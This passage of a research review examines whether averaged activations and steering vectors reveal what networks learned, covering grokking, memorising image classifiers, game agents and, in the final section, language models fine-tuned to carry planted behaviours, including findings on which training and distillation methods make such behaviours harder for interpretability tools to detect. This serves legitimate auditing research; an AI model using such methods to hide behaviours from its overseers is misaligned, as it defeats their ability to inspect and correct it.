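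In the large-dataset networks, the average should work for the five features in the pentagon, because inputs that share one of these features all move towards the same corner. It should fail for the other 9,995 features, which the networks barely represent. Steering can therefore fail even in a network that generalises, if the network did not learn to represent the property.

### One network that passes from memorising to adding

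The toy networks were trained separately on different amounts of data. Grokking lets researchers compare a memorised and a general solution in the same network. In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply on new data.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what changes inside the network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the kind used in today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113 (that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113). The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

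The final network adds by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w is a frequency equal to 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines them, using standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct sum.
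4. It does this for five frequencies and adds the scores, so that the waves reinforce each other only at the correct answer.

These are general features, because the network uses the same sines and cosines for every pair. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network depends on these features. Ten directions in its last hidden layer carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies. Removing those directions raised the loss from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else in the layer halved the original loss.

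Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They calculated a restricted loss using only the five frequencies in the network's output, so it falls as the general mechanism improves. They also calculated an excluded loss, which is the error on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network can answer those pairs by memorisation alone, because a memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies and barely suffer from losing five.

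| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400, memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400, circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000, cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network contained both a memorised solution and a general one, and it gradually shifted from the first to the second for its training answers. Its test loss barely reflected this shift, and improved suddenly only when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, which had presumably been spoiling the answers to new pairs. A network can therefore have a general feature well before it performs well on unseen inputs.

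Other work on small networks also finds an overlap. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied a task where the network must tell whether a few relevant bits of a string contain an odd or even number of ones. They describe a competition between a dense group of neurons, which dominates at first but generalises poorly, and a sparse group that later takes over. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides training into a memorisation phase and two generalisation phases. A jump in accuracy alone would not establish any of this. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced such a jump in purely linear networks and showed that it can be an artefact of how accuracy is measured. Nanda and colleagues based their case on reverse-engineering the mechanism, which took a great deal of manual work for a single simple task.

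Averaging activations brings out what they share, so some steering vectors should start working during circuit formation, before test accuracy rises. Which ones do depends on what the researcher averages. The activations for all pairs with the same sum should gather around one point, so their mean should represent that sum. But a vector meant to increase the sum by one would fail. Each increase is a small step around a circle, and the direction of the step depends on the starting point. Over a full turn the steps cancel exactly, so the average activation difference is zero even though the feature is fully general. A shared feature therefore does not guarantee activation differences that point in similar directions.

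### Why the general mechanism wins

The leading explanation of the transition is based on circuit efficiency. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a circuit, an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers, as efficient if it produces high scores for its answers with small weights. Training rewards confident correct answers and weight decay penalises large weights, so together they favour the more efficient of two circuits that both fit the training data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example it stores, whereas a general circuit already handles the extra examples. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit should therefore be more efficient, and the transition to it is delayed if it is also slower to learn.

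Varma and colleagues measured the weight sizes needed for memorisation and generalisation separately, using networks trained on random labels for the first and networks dominated by the trigonometric algorithm for the second. For the same output scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the general ones did not. The theory also predicted that a network that had generalised could revert to memorising. To test this, they took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a critical subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and changing the strength of the weight decay did not change that size. Near the critical size, they looked for mixtures of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with clear partial generalisation, one of them at 83% test accuracy.

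Further training on a narrow dataset could cause this reversal, replacing a general feature with example-specific ones even if the network still answers the training questions correctly. A steering vector computed before that training might then stop working. Nobody has tested this in these networks.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that some networks grok without weight decay, so their explanation is at least incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. They add that realistic tasks involve many circuits that vary in efficiency and learning speed, so one should not expect such a clean switch. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives an alternative account, in which the data distribution determines which solutions training can settle into, and general and memorising solutions can be available at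 once. As in the toy model, the amount of data does not determine the outcome on its own. With 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 127, a low learning rate led to the general solution and a higher one to memorisation.

The amount of training data appears to have the largest influence on when a network generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) compared 384 training configurations on modular arithmetic. In its fitted formula, doubling the data brings generalisation about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width brings it only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation. It may not hold for the smallest datasets, because Varma and colleagues note that the delay before generalisation grows faster than exponentially there as data become scarcer.

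### Activations before and after the transition

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) addresses the question of averages more directly by measuring how tightly activations cluster during grokking. The measure groups inputs by their correct answer, then divides the mean squared distance between the group averages by the mean squared distance of activations from their own group's average. A high value means that the averages are far apart and represent their members well. Golwala computed it in the second-to-last layer on inputs held out of training, so the network could not raise the value by memorising them.

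Before the transition, activations for the same answer were scattered. In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio rose past 2.5 times its earlier baseline before test accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five items, the ratio passed this threshold at step 5,400 and accuracy reached 95% at step 20,200. In a single run with more training data (40% of the pairs), the ratio crossed the threshold 500 steps after the transition. Golwala also found that the rise did not reliably predict how soon accuracy would follow. In another set of runs, accuracy 200 steps after the threshold ranged from 7% to 99%.

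This is evidence for the third and fourth steps of the argument, but the groups are the network's own answers, which the last layers have to bring together anyway. Steering usually concerns properties such as flattery that no output label defines. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar change in a 23-layer network that classifies digits, where projections of training and test activations overlap substantially only after grokking. It also argues that a move from memorising to generalising can't fully explain grokking in deep networks.

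There appears to be no published study that compares the effects of steering vectors computed before and after a network groks. The nearest test uses image generators. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first studied a small network that removes noise from images. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, training has a stable solution in which each stored image has its own hidden neuron, and another in which groups of neurons capture the main ways that similar images vary. Networks trained on 5 and 10,000 photographs of faces matched the first and second descriptions respectively. If the training data contain duplicates, a network can store those and generalise about the rest, much as Jermyn's network did with its repeated example.

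The activations of images stored in this way are at right angles to one another, like separate entries in a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same concentration of activity on a few neurons in large image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. They distinguished 500 memorised images from 500 new ones by how unevenly each image activated the neurons, with an AUROC of 0.987.

They then steered Stable Diffusion by averaging its activations over 100 images in a chosen style and adding the mean while the model generated another image. New images took on the style gradually as the strength rose. Memorised images barely changed until the strength passed some threshold, then changed abruptly. They showed example images but did not measure steerability. They also used the same kind of mean for both groups, so the experiment shows that memorised images respond poorly to a vector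 computed from other images. It did not test a vector computed from memorised examples, which is the case that the argument about averages bears on most directly.

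## Image classifiers and game agents trained to memorise or generalise

Nobody has a complete list of the features in real photographs, so researchers can't check an image classifier's features against the true ones, as they could with toy models. But they can control whether there is anything general to learn, either by breaking the link between images and labels or by changing how many situations a game-playing agent meets in training. Some of these studies compare separate networks, and others compare how a single network handles different inputs. The second kind gives more direct evidence on whether a steering vector can be informative.

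### Random labels

Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. In the random-label design, the researcher shuffles the labels once before training, so a photograph of a cat may be labelled "ship" throughout. The features that cats share no longer predict the label, so a network can reach perfect training accuracy only by memorising each photograph's label. Large networks do this, but their accuracy on new photographs stays near the 10% expected from guessing. Shuffling only some of the labels produces networks that memorise part of the data and generalise from the rest.

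The architecture, photographs and training procedure can stay the same, so systematic differences between the two groups of networks should come from the labels. However, photographs with shuffled labels still contain edges, textures and objects, and a network may learn general features for these and use them to tell the photographs apart. "Memorising network" therefore describes how the network gets from a photograph to a label, and some of its intermediate representations may be quite general.

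### Similarity between separate networks

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) asked whether networks that memorise the same labels end up with similar activations. They trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on a single shuffled set of those labels, with different random starting weights within each group.

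Comparing two networks neuron by neuron would be pointless, because the tenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the tenth neuron in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by comparing weighted sums of neurons:

1. Show both networks the same images and record one number per image for each neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Find a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's whose values across the images correlate as strongly as possible.
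3. Find the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continue until the smaller layer has no dimensions left.
4. Average the correlations and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio noticed that many directions in a layer's activity keep changing after the network's performance has settled. They regarded these directions as noise, so they gave more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

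In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, probably because any network that classifies photographs needs detectors for edges and other simple patterns. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike than those trained on shuffled labels. Two memorising networks resembled each other no more than either resembled a generalising network, even though the two had learned the same labels. At the output, networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but only the generalising networks agreed on new ones.

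Even the generalising networks differed considerably in their later layers. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the true labels with various learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters that matched the learning rates, although many had similar test accuracy. So networks can generalise about equally well with different internal representations.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) studied the disagreement on new images in more detail. They trained 20 networks on true labels, 20 on one fixed set of random labels, and 20 on images made of random pixels. They measured disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty of the networks' separate predictions from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. The result is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities. On the training images, the memorising networks converged almost completely.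 On new images, they became more confident as training went on and disagreed more. They would have agreed if every network had given each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, by a shared standard of similarity.

Networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much on new inputs as if each had picked a class independently. Networks trained on real photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, so they may still have had something in common. But Attri and Guth mention further experiments in which the predicted labels for new photographs were spread evenly over the classes, which is hard to reconcile with much agreement.

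They also found that the more photographs a network was learning, the fewer times it had to see each one before memorising its label. According to their fitted curve for random labels, a network needs to see each photograph about 59 times to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 photographs, but only about 36 times with 50,000. The number also fell when they kept the number of training updates per pass constant, though they ran each configuration only once. If the network memorised each label independently, like an entry in a lookup table, the number should not depend on the size of the dataset. Learning some examples therefore makes others easier to memorise, by a mechanism that nobody has identified, but this doesn't require the examples to share a feature once training is over.

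These comparisons between networks provide little evidence about whether averages within one network are informative. Suppose two networks store the same photographs at the same positions around a circle, with no relation between a photograph's position and its content. The CCA distance between the networks would be zero, but in both, the average position of the cat photographs would lie near the centre of the circle and represent nothing. Another pair of networks could be dissimilar under CCA because one recognises every cat by its shape and the other by its fur, yet the average for cats would be informative in each. Stephenson and colleagues likewise object that comparative measures offer limited insight into any specific network.

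### Variation between inputs within one network

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, came closer to measuring what is lost by averaging. They recorded the activations of 50 training images of one class at some layer, then used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of the same k patterns, with no negative weights. They ran the rest of the network on the approximated activations and checked how many images it still classified correctly. With k = 1, every activation becomes a multiple of one pattern, which is close to representing the whole class by its mean.

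They applied this test to 60 networks with different proportions of shuffled labels. In the deeper layers, networks that had memorised more needed more patterns to keep their accuracy. The networks hardly differed up to about the sixth of the 11 layers, and the gap opened between the sixth and tenth. In the eleventh, just before the output, images of the same class came together again in all the networks. Networks trained entirely on random labels went through the same stages, but in earlier layers.

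The relationship also held without artificial labels. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk trained 96 classifiers on the true CIFAR-10 labels under various settings. Classifiers with more compressible activations tended to make fewer additional errors on new images, with a correlation of −0.82 between compressibility and generalisation error. They then studied 50 classes within VGG-19, a large classifier trained on about a thousand kinds of object. It tended to classify new images more accurately in classes whose training images produced more compressible activations, with a correlation of 0.78. This result links shared activations to generalisation within a single network.

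In VGG-19, using only a few patterns raised accuracy above its normal level. Collins and colleagues interpret this as the removal of noise, which users of steering vectors also hope to achieve by averaging. But every image in a batch belonged to the same class, so the approximation could correct a misclassified image by pulling it towards the majority. This correction uses information from the other 49 images, which isn't available when a network processes one image at a time.

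Stephenson and colleagues studied a network trained on photographs with half of the labels shuffled. They grouped the mislabelled photographs by their true labels and, separately, by the labels used in training, then measured how compact and separable the groups were at each layer. The early layers grouped the photographs by their true labels, even after the network had memorised the wrong ones. Grouping by wrong label appeared abruptly in the last few layers, where grouping by true label weakened. Resetting late layers to their weights from earlier in training restored some of the network's ability to generalise.

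Averaging this network's early-layer activations over images of cats would therefore probably give a vector that represents cats quite well. Adding that vector to another photograph's activation might still have no consistent effect on the predicted label, because the later layers have learned to give mislabelled cats arbitrary labels. A researcher who checks only whether activations are similar across cats could choose a layer where they are and miss that later layers use them in example-specific ways.

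### Agreement on training images and on new ones

The last hidden layer can mislead researchers in the opposite way, because its activations for training images of the same class can be nearly identical even when the network has purely memorised the labels. Late in training, these activations often converge on the class mean, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which this happened even with completely random labels.

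Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of images with between 2.5% and 40% of the labels corrupted. They measured memorisation as the distance between the activations of training images with corrupted labels and the average activation of new images in the same class. As memorisation increased, the activations of new images spread out more relative to the distance between the classes. Under the most common training objective, this increase was roughly linear until memorisation became large. They attribute the spread to the network learning to place similar images far apart, which makes it less consistent on new images.

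Training activations can also be misleading when a network is trained on ordinary labels. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that activations collapse for training images in many realistic settings, but not for new images. With larger training sets, the activations for new images of the same class moved closer together, while those for training images spread further apart. Someone who looked only at training images would therefore think the network trained on more data had less consistent features.

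*Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026) reports that mislabelled images stayed scattered away from their classes, while the class means kept nearly the same regular arrangement as in a network trained on clean labels. This collapse is less complete than in the experiments Nguyen and colleagues cite. In such a network, a class's mean would describe most of its members well but the memorised ones badly.

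Consistent activations can also come from a shortcut. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) measured how much each neuron's activation varied between examples. It varied more than usual in networks trained on shuffled labels, as one would expect if the networks handled each example separately. They then gave networks a shortcut by colouring images of the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red. The more reliably the colour predicted the label in training, the less the activations varied and the worse the networks did on images where the colour no longer helped. A DistilBERT language model that learned to judge film reviews by single adjectives showed the same pattern.

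A network that has learned only colour would easily pass a test of directional agreement, because its activation differences between low and high digits would point in similar directions. A steering vector computed from those differences might reliably change the network's answers, but it would represent colour. Bansal and colleagues call reliance on such a heuristic memorisation, the same term they use for memorising individual examples, although a colour feature is general because the network uses it in the same way across many inputs. When a feature generalises, the average of the activation differences represents what the network uses, which may not be what the researcher intended.

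### Removing random units and removing shared directions

Removing some of a network's activations can show which ones it uses. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in trained classifiers, meaning that they set the units' activations to zero. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a feature map (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image). The researchers ablated more and more units in random order and recorded how training accuracy fell.

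They expected memorising networks to be more fragile, because a network that stores every label separately uses more of its capacity than one that has found a simple rule, so removing units at random is more likely to damage something important. The results matched this prediction on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although the order did not always match the proportion of shuffled labels exactly. These networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units at once.

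Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the ablations on 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on the true labels. These had the same architecture and data but differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, robustness changed abruptly with generalisation rather than gradually, possibly because training led to a few distinct kinds of solution, but the relationship also appeared within groups of similar networks. In another 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

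Collins and colleagues got an apparently opposite result when they chose which directions to remove. They used NMF, and separately principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance), to identify the main patterns in a batch's activations, then subtracted those patterns and ran the rest of the network. Performance fell most in the networks that had not memorised. They present this as evidence against the view that generalising networks are robust to the loss of single directions.

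Both results make sense if a generalising network concentrates information about a class in a few directions, each spread over many units. In an idealised generalising network with a layer of 100 units, every image of one class might activate each unit by 0.1, and the next layer sums the activations along this shared direction. Removing ten random units leaves 90% of the signal for every image, which is probably enough for the right answer, while removing the shared direction eliminates the signal entirely.

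In an idealised memorising network of 100 units, each of the 50 images activates its own unit by 1. Removing ten random units completely erases five images on average. Removing the direction of the batch's mean takes away only 2% of each image's signal, because each image's unit carries a fiftieth of the mean's weight. The same explanation fits random noise, which spreads over all 100 dimensions, so little of it falls along the shared direction.

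Steering is more like the experiment by Collins and colleagues than like random ablation, because a steering vector acts along a direction chosen for what many inputs share. Their result suggests that such directions are more important to networks that generalise. However, steering adds a vector rather than removing a direction, and a network that fails without a direction may still respond unpredictably to steering along it.

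Morcos, Barrett and colleagues scored each unit's class selectivity by comparing its mean activation on the class that activated it most with its mean activation on all the other classes. In the network trained on digits, this score had almost no correlation (0.095) with how much removing the unit hurt performance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.43, so the more selective units were, if anything, less important. A large difference between class means in a single unit is therefore a poor sign that the network depends on that unit, although the researchers did not test whether this also holds for directions that combine many units.

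They also found that fixing a unit at its mean activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. This may be because these units output zero for many images and a large value for a few, so they rarely output the mean.

### Game agents trained on few or many levels

Random labels are an extreme way to force memorisation. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead changed how varied the training data was. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can train one agent on a hundred fixed levels and another on a hundred thousand. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them.

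The network receives a small image of the game and outputs probabilities for its next action and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of completing the level. To find features, Hilton and colleagues estimated how much each activation in one layer raised or lowered this value. They then applied NMF to the estimates from a few thousand frames, which gave eight directions per agent. Two researchers rated these directions without being told how many levels each agent had trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its influence on the value made sense. For instance, a feature that responds to background scenery should not affect the value.

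Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each number of levels. The table gives the average share of new levels the two agents completed, and the share of features the researchers considered interpretable.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features, average | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
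| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so their training performance did not reveal these differences. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and the agent's value estimate rose smoothly as it advanced. Hilton and colleagues suggest that it had memorised how many steps remained in each level.

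The ratings are rough. For one 100-level agent, one researcher considered 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value function which agents had trained on few levels, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Interpretability also did not always rise with performance. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents improved by 11 percentage points on new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. Still, the share of interpretable features rose from under 20% to over 80% between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, which is much larger than the disagreement between raters.

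Their explanation, the diversity hypothesis, is that a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours or objects, are likely to be interpretable only if the training data vary enough at that level, and that enough variety usually makes them so. When the data vary little, a network can do well in training without learning features that generalise, and only fairly general features are likely to be interpretable. Variety is not always enough, because a network won't learn a feature that is irrelevant to its task.

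The phrase about levels of abstraction comes from a pattern within the agents trained on varied game levels. CoinRun randomises where objects appear, and the interpretable features were all in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and earlier layers seemed mostly to memorise arrangements of coloured pixels. It also has only a few fixed rules, and the features in later layers were hard to decipher. A researcher looking for a good steering vector might therefore consider what varied in the training data as well as how much data there was.

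Hilton and colleagues also tried to increase the visual variety by retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork and with noise added to the images. A standard method for visualising features had previously produced only clouds of colour, and it worked no better after the retraining. The researchers suspect that variety must be relevant to the task, and that playing CoinRun needs little visual skill. They describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

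The hypothesis is about whether varied data leads to general features, but human ratings measure generality only indirectly, because a feature could be general and still hard to name. Applying NMF to thousands of pooled frames also favours features that recur across frames, so it might miss those that an agent uses in only one level. If it does miss them, the low ratings partly reflect a failure of the tool on memorising agents. The argument about averages predicts the same kind of failure for steering vectors.

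Even a recurring direction may represent more than one thing. In the agent trained on varied levels, the direction that responded strongly to coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed. The network can separate the two meanings by position, but averaging over the whole screen would mix them.

To test whether the network used these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the agent trained on varied levels so that its later layers could no longer read the buzzsaw direction. Across 10,000 levels, the share lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. A single direction therefore affected how the agent handled buzzsaws in a wide range of situations, which supports the inference that a network will use a general feature the same way in new cases. The agent also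 had other ways to detect buzzsaws, because the unedited agent lost even more levels to them (32%) when they were completely invisible.

Hilton and colleagues report such edits only for the agent trained on varied levels. Repeating them in the agents trained on 100 or 1,000 levels would show whether an intervention along a shared direction becomes less reliable when an agent memorises. The researchers published the weights of all these agents, so the comparison would require no new training.

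## Language models fine-tuned to carry a planted behaviour

Researchers cannot control what a large language model might have memorised in the way they did with shuffled labels and fixed game levels, because the model learns from too much varied text. They can, however, control a later and much smaller stage of training, in which they fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on data that instil one known behaviour, such as recommending the wrong oven temperature for cakes. Many papers call the resulting planted-behaviour model a model organism. Because researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. They can also instil the same behaviour by several training methods to see whether the tool's success depends on the method.

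The original model is usually available too, so researchers can subtract its activation for a token from the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token. This model difference compares two models on one input, unlike the subtraction used for ordinary steering vectors. These experiments mainly concern the third and fourth steps of the argument about averages, because they test whether model differences point in similar directions and whether their mean represents what the model learned.

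### A shift that appears on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted-behaviour models based on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six on a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a love of cats from sequences of numbers. For each one, the researchers computed a mean model difference:

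1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the planted behaviour.
2. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation for each of the first five tokens.
3. They averaged the results over all passages, separately for each of the five positions.

Two tools translate these means into tokens. The logit lens applies the model's own final step, which turns an activation into scores for possible next tokens, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, and records its next-token predictions. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For the model trained to express a love of cats, the relevant tokens included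 "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned model with these means while it answered unrelated prompts. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". In general, the steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data.

To test how much this reveals, they gave the token lists and steered answers to GPT-5, which could also send the models five prompts. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no information from activations. High grades required details, such as individual false facts, and GPT-5 scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. The mean therefore revealed the subject of the training data much more reliably than it revealed what the model had learned about that subject.

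### Why narrow training produces the shift

If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related text more likely in every context, because no document in the dataset penalises this. In the earlier notation, where each difference is a shared part c plus a remainder, this constant bias is c, and averaging over thousands of passages removes most of the remainder.

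Minder and colleagues tested this account by removing the shift. They replaced only the part of each fine-tuned activation that lay along the mean model difference with the corresponding part of the original model's activation. This increased the error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary text, it reduced the error in two models and slightly increased it in the third, by about as much as replacing comparison directions did. They conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. If so, a failure of network generalisation can appear as an extremely consistent direction, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a lookup table.

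If this explanation is right, adding unrelated training data should weaken the shift. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding only 4,000 made the traces much weaker. When there were equal numbers of each, GPT-5 no longer earned an average grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so some of the drop may have occurred because the behaviour was weaker rather than because it was harder to read from the activations. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

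### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues trained models to show the same behaviour about equally often, so that they could separate the behaviour's readability from its strength. They planted eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Their 61 models come from two small base models, Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, which has public training data. Some of the 61 are copies trained on the same data in a different order or on newly generated data.

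Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model. They use three kinds of training, each run once with only relevant data and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The first kind uses transcripts of a model showing the behaviour, and the second uses synthetic documents in which the behaviour is implicit. The third is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to favour responses that show the behaviour over responses that don't. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats OLMo's original preference training after altering or adding fewer than 2.5% of its 378,301 examples. This is closer to how a model might acquire a behaviour by accident.

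The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the model versions trained for each behaviour showed it at similar rates on held-out prompts. For instance, the OLMo versions trained to prefer Italian food showed the preference in 9–15% of relevant answers, compared with 3% for the original model. On irrelevant prompts, the trained models in the main comparison showed their behaviour 0.14% of the time on average.

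The researchers then tried to recover each behaviour in four ways. They steered with the mean model difference, and they read model differences with the logit lens and with the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for changes in representation between layers. They also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. For steering and the oracles, another language model had to guess the behaviour. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour picked the relevant tokens from the top 100, and the score was their total probability.

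The OLMo models that mention submarines show how much the results can vary. The table gives last-layer logit lens scores for all but the document-trained versions, which Szablewski and colleagues excluded because those models' ordinary answers made the behaviour too easy to guess.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Probability of relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
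| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, even though the model with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often. Most of this readability depends on having the original model for comparison. Applying the logit lens to the fine-tuned activations alone reduced the score of 0.687 to about 0.00001.

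The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the reading tool, so these results don't establish an overall order. Integrated DPO came closest to a consistent pattern, with steering and activation-oracle scores that were generally the lowest or second lowest for every behaviour in both base models, although the logit lens worked comparatively well on the integrated Italian-food model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the large gaps between methods are not specific to one training run. But Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake models, which were hard to read anyway.

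Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues, who found a clear reduction with much less unrelated data. Matching the strength of the behaviour may explain part of the conflict, because a diluted dataset can require more training to produce the same behaviour. For the cake facts, the mixed DPO model was trained on about 6,750 relevant examples and the unmixed one on 2,688. The two studies also used different unrelated data, and about 36% of the chat data that Szablewski and colleagues added were duplicates.

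### Passing a behaviour from model to model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. They paired Gemma teachers with OLMo students and vice versa, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits through hidden patterns in the answers. They trained each student until it showed the planted behaviour about as often as its teacher did.

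Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models and 16.3% of attempts on their students. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO teachers and 28.9% for students of teachers trained on transcripts. Distillation from an ordinary DPO model therefore hid the behaviour at least as well as integrated training and cost much less.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning is easier to detect partly because its data are stylistically odd. A student sees the behaviour only in its teacher's normal style of writing, so it doesn't inherit this oddness. If so, a tool that detects the behaviour in the teacher may be responding partly to the style of the training data. They did not test this directly. Some teachers had received no training and showed the behaviour only because they were prompted to. The behaviour was easier to detect in their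 students, but some of these students also showed it more often on irrelevant prompts, which confounds the comparison.

Training can also damage a model's other abilities, which may affect the tools' results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reran the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo models. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the easier its planted behaviour was to read, with a correlation of 0.76. This seems inconsistent with the idea that readability is mainly a symptom of overfitting, because the most overfitted models would probably have lost the most general ability.

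The relationship was less clear in the medical models that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to show demographic biases. Among models with a racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge had more bias-related tokens in their activations, but among models with a gender bias, those that had kept better conversational ability had fewer. These correlations use different measures of ability, so they can't show whether damage itself makes a model easier or harder to read.

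### A broad behaviour from one vector

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model more than its training examples state. For example, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. A model that has seen only distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities may identify the city. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and it looks like strong evidence that the model has learned a general concept.

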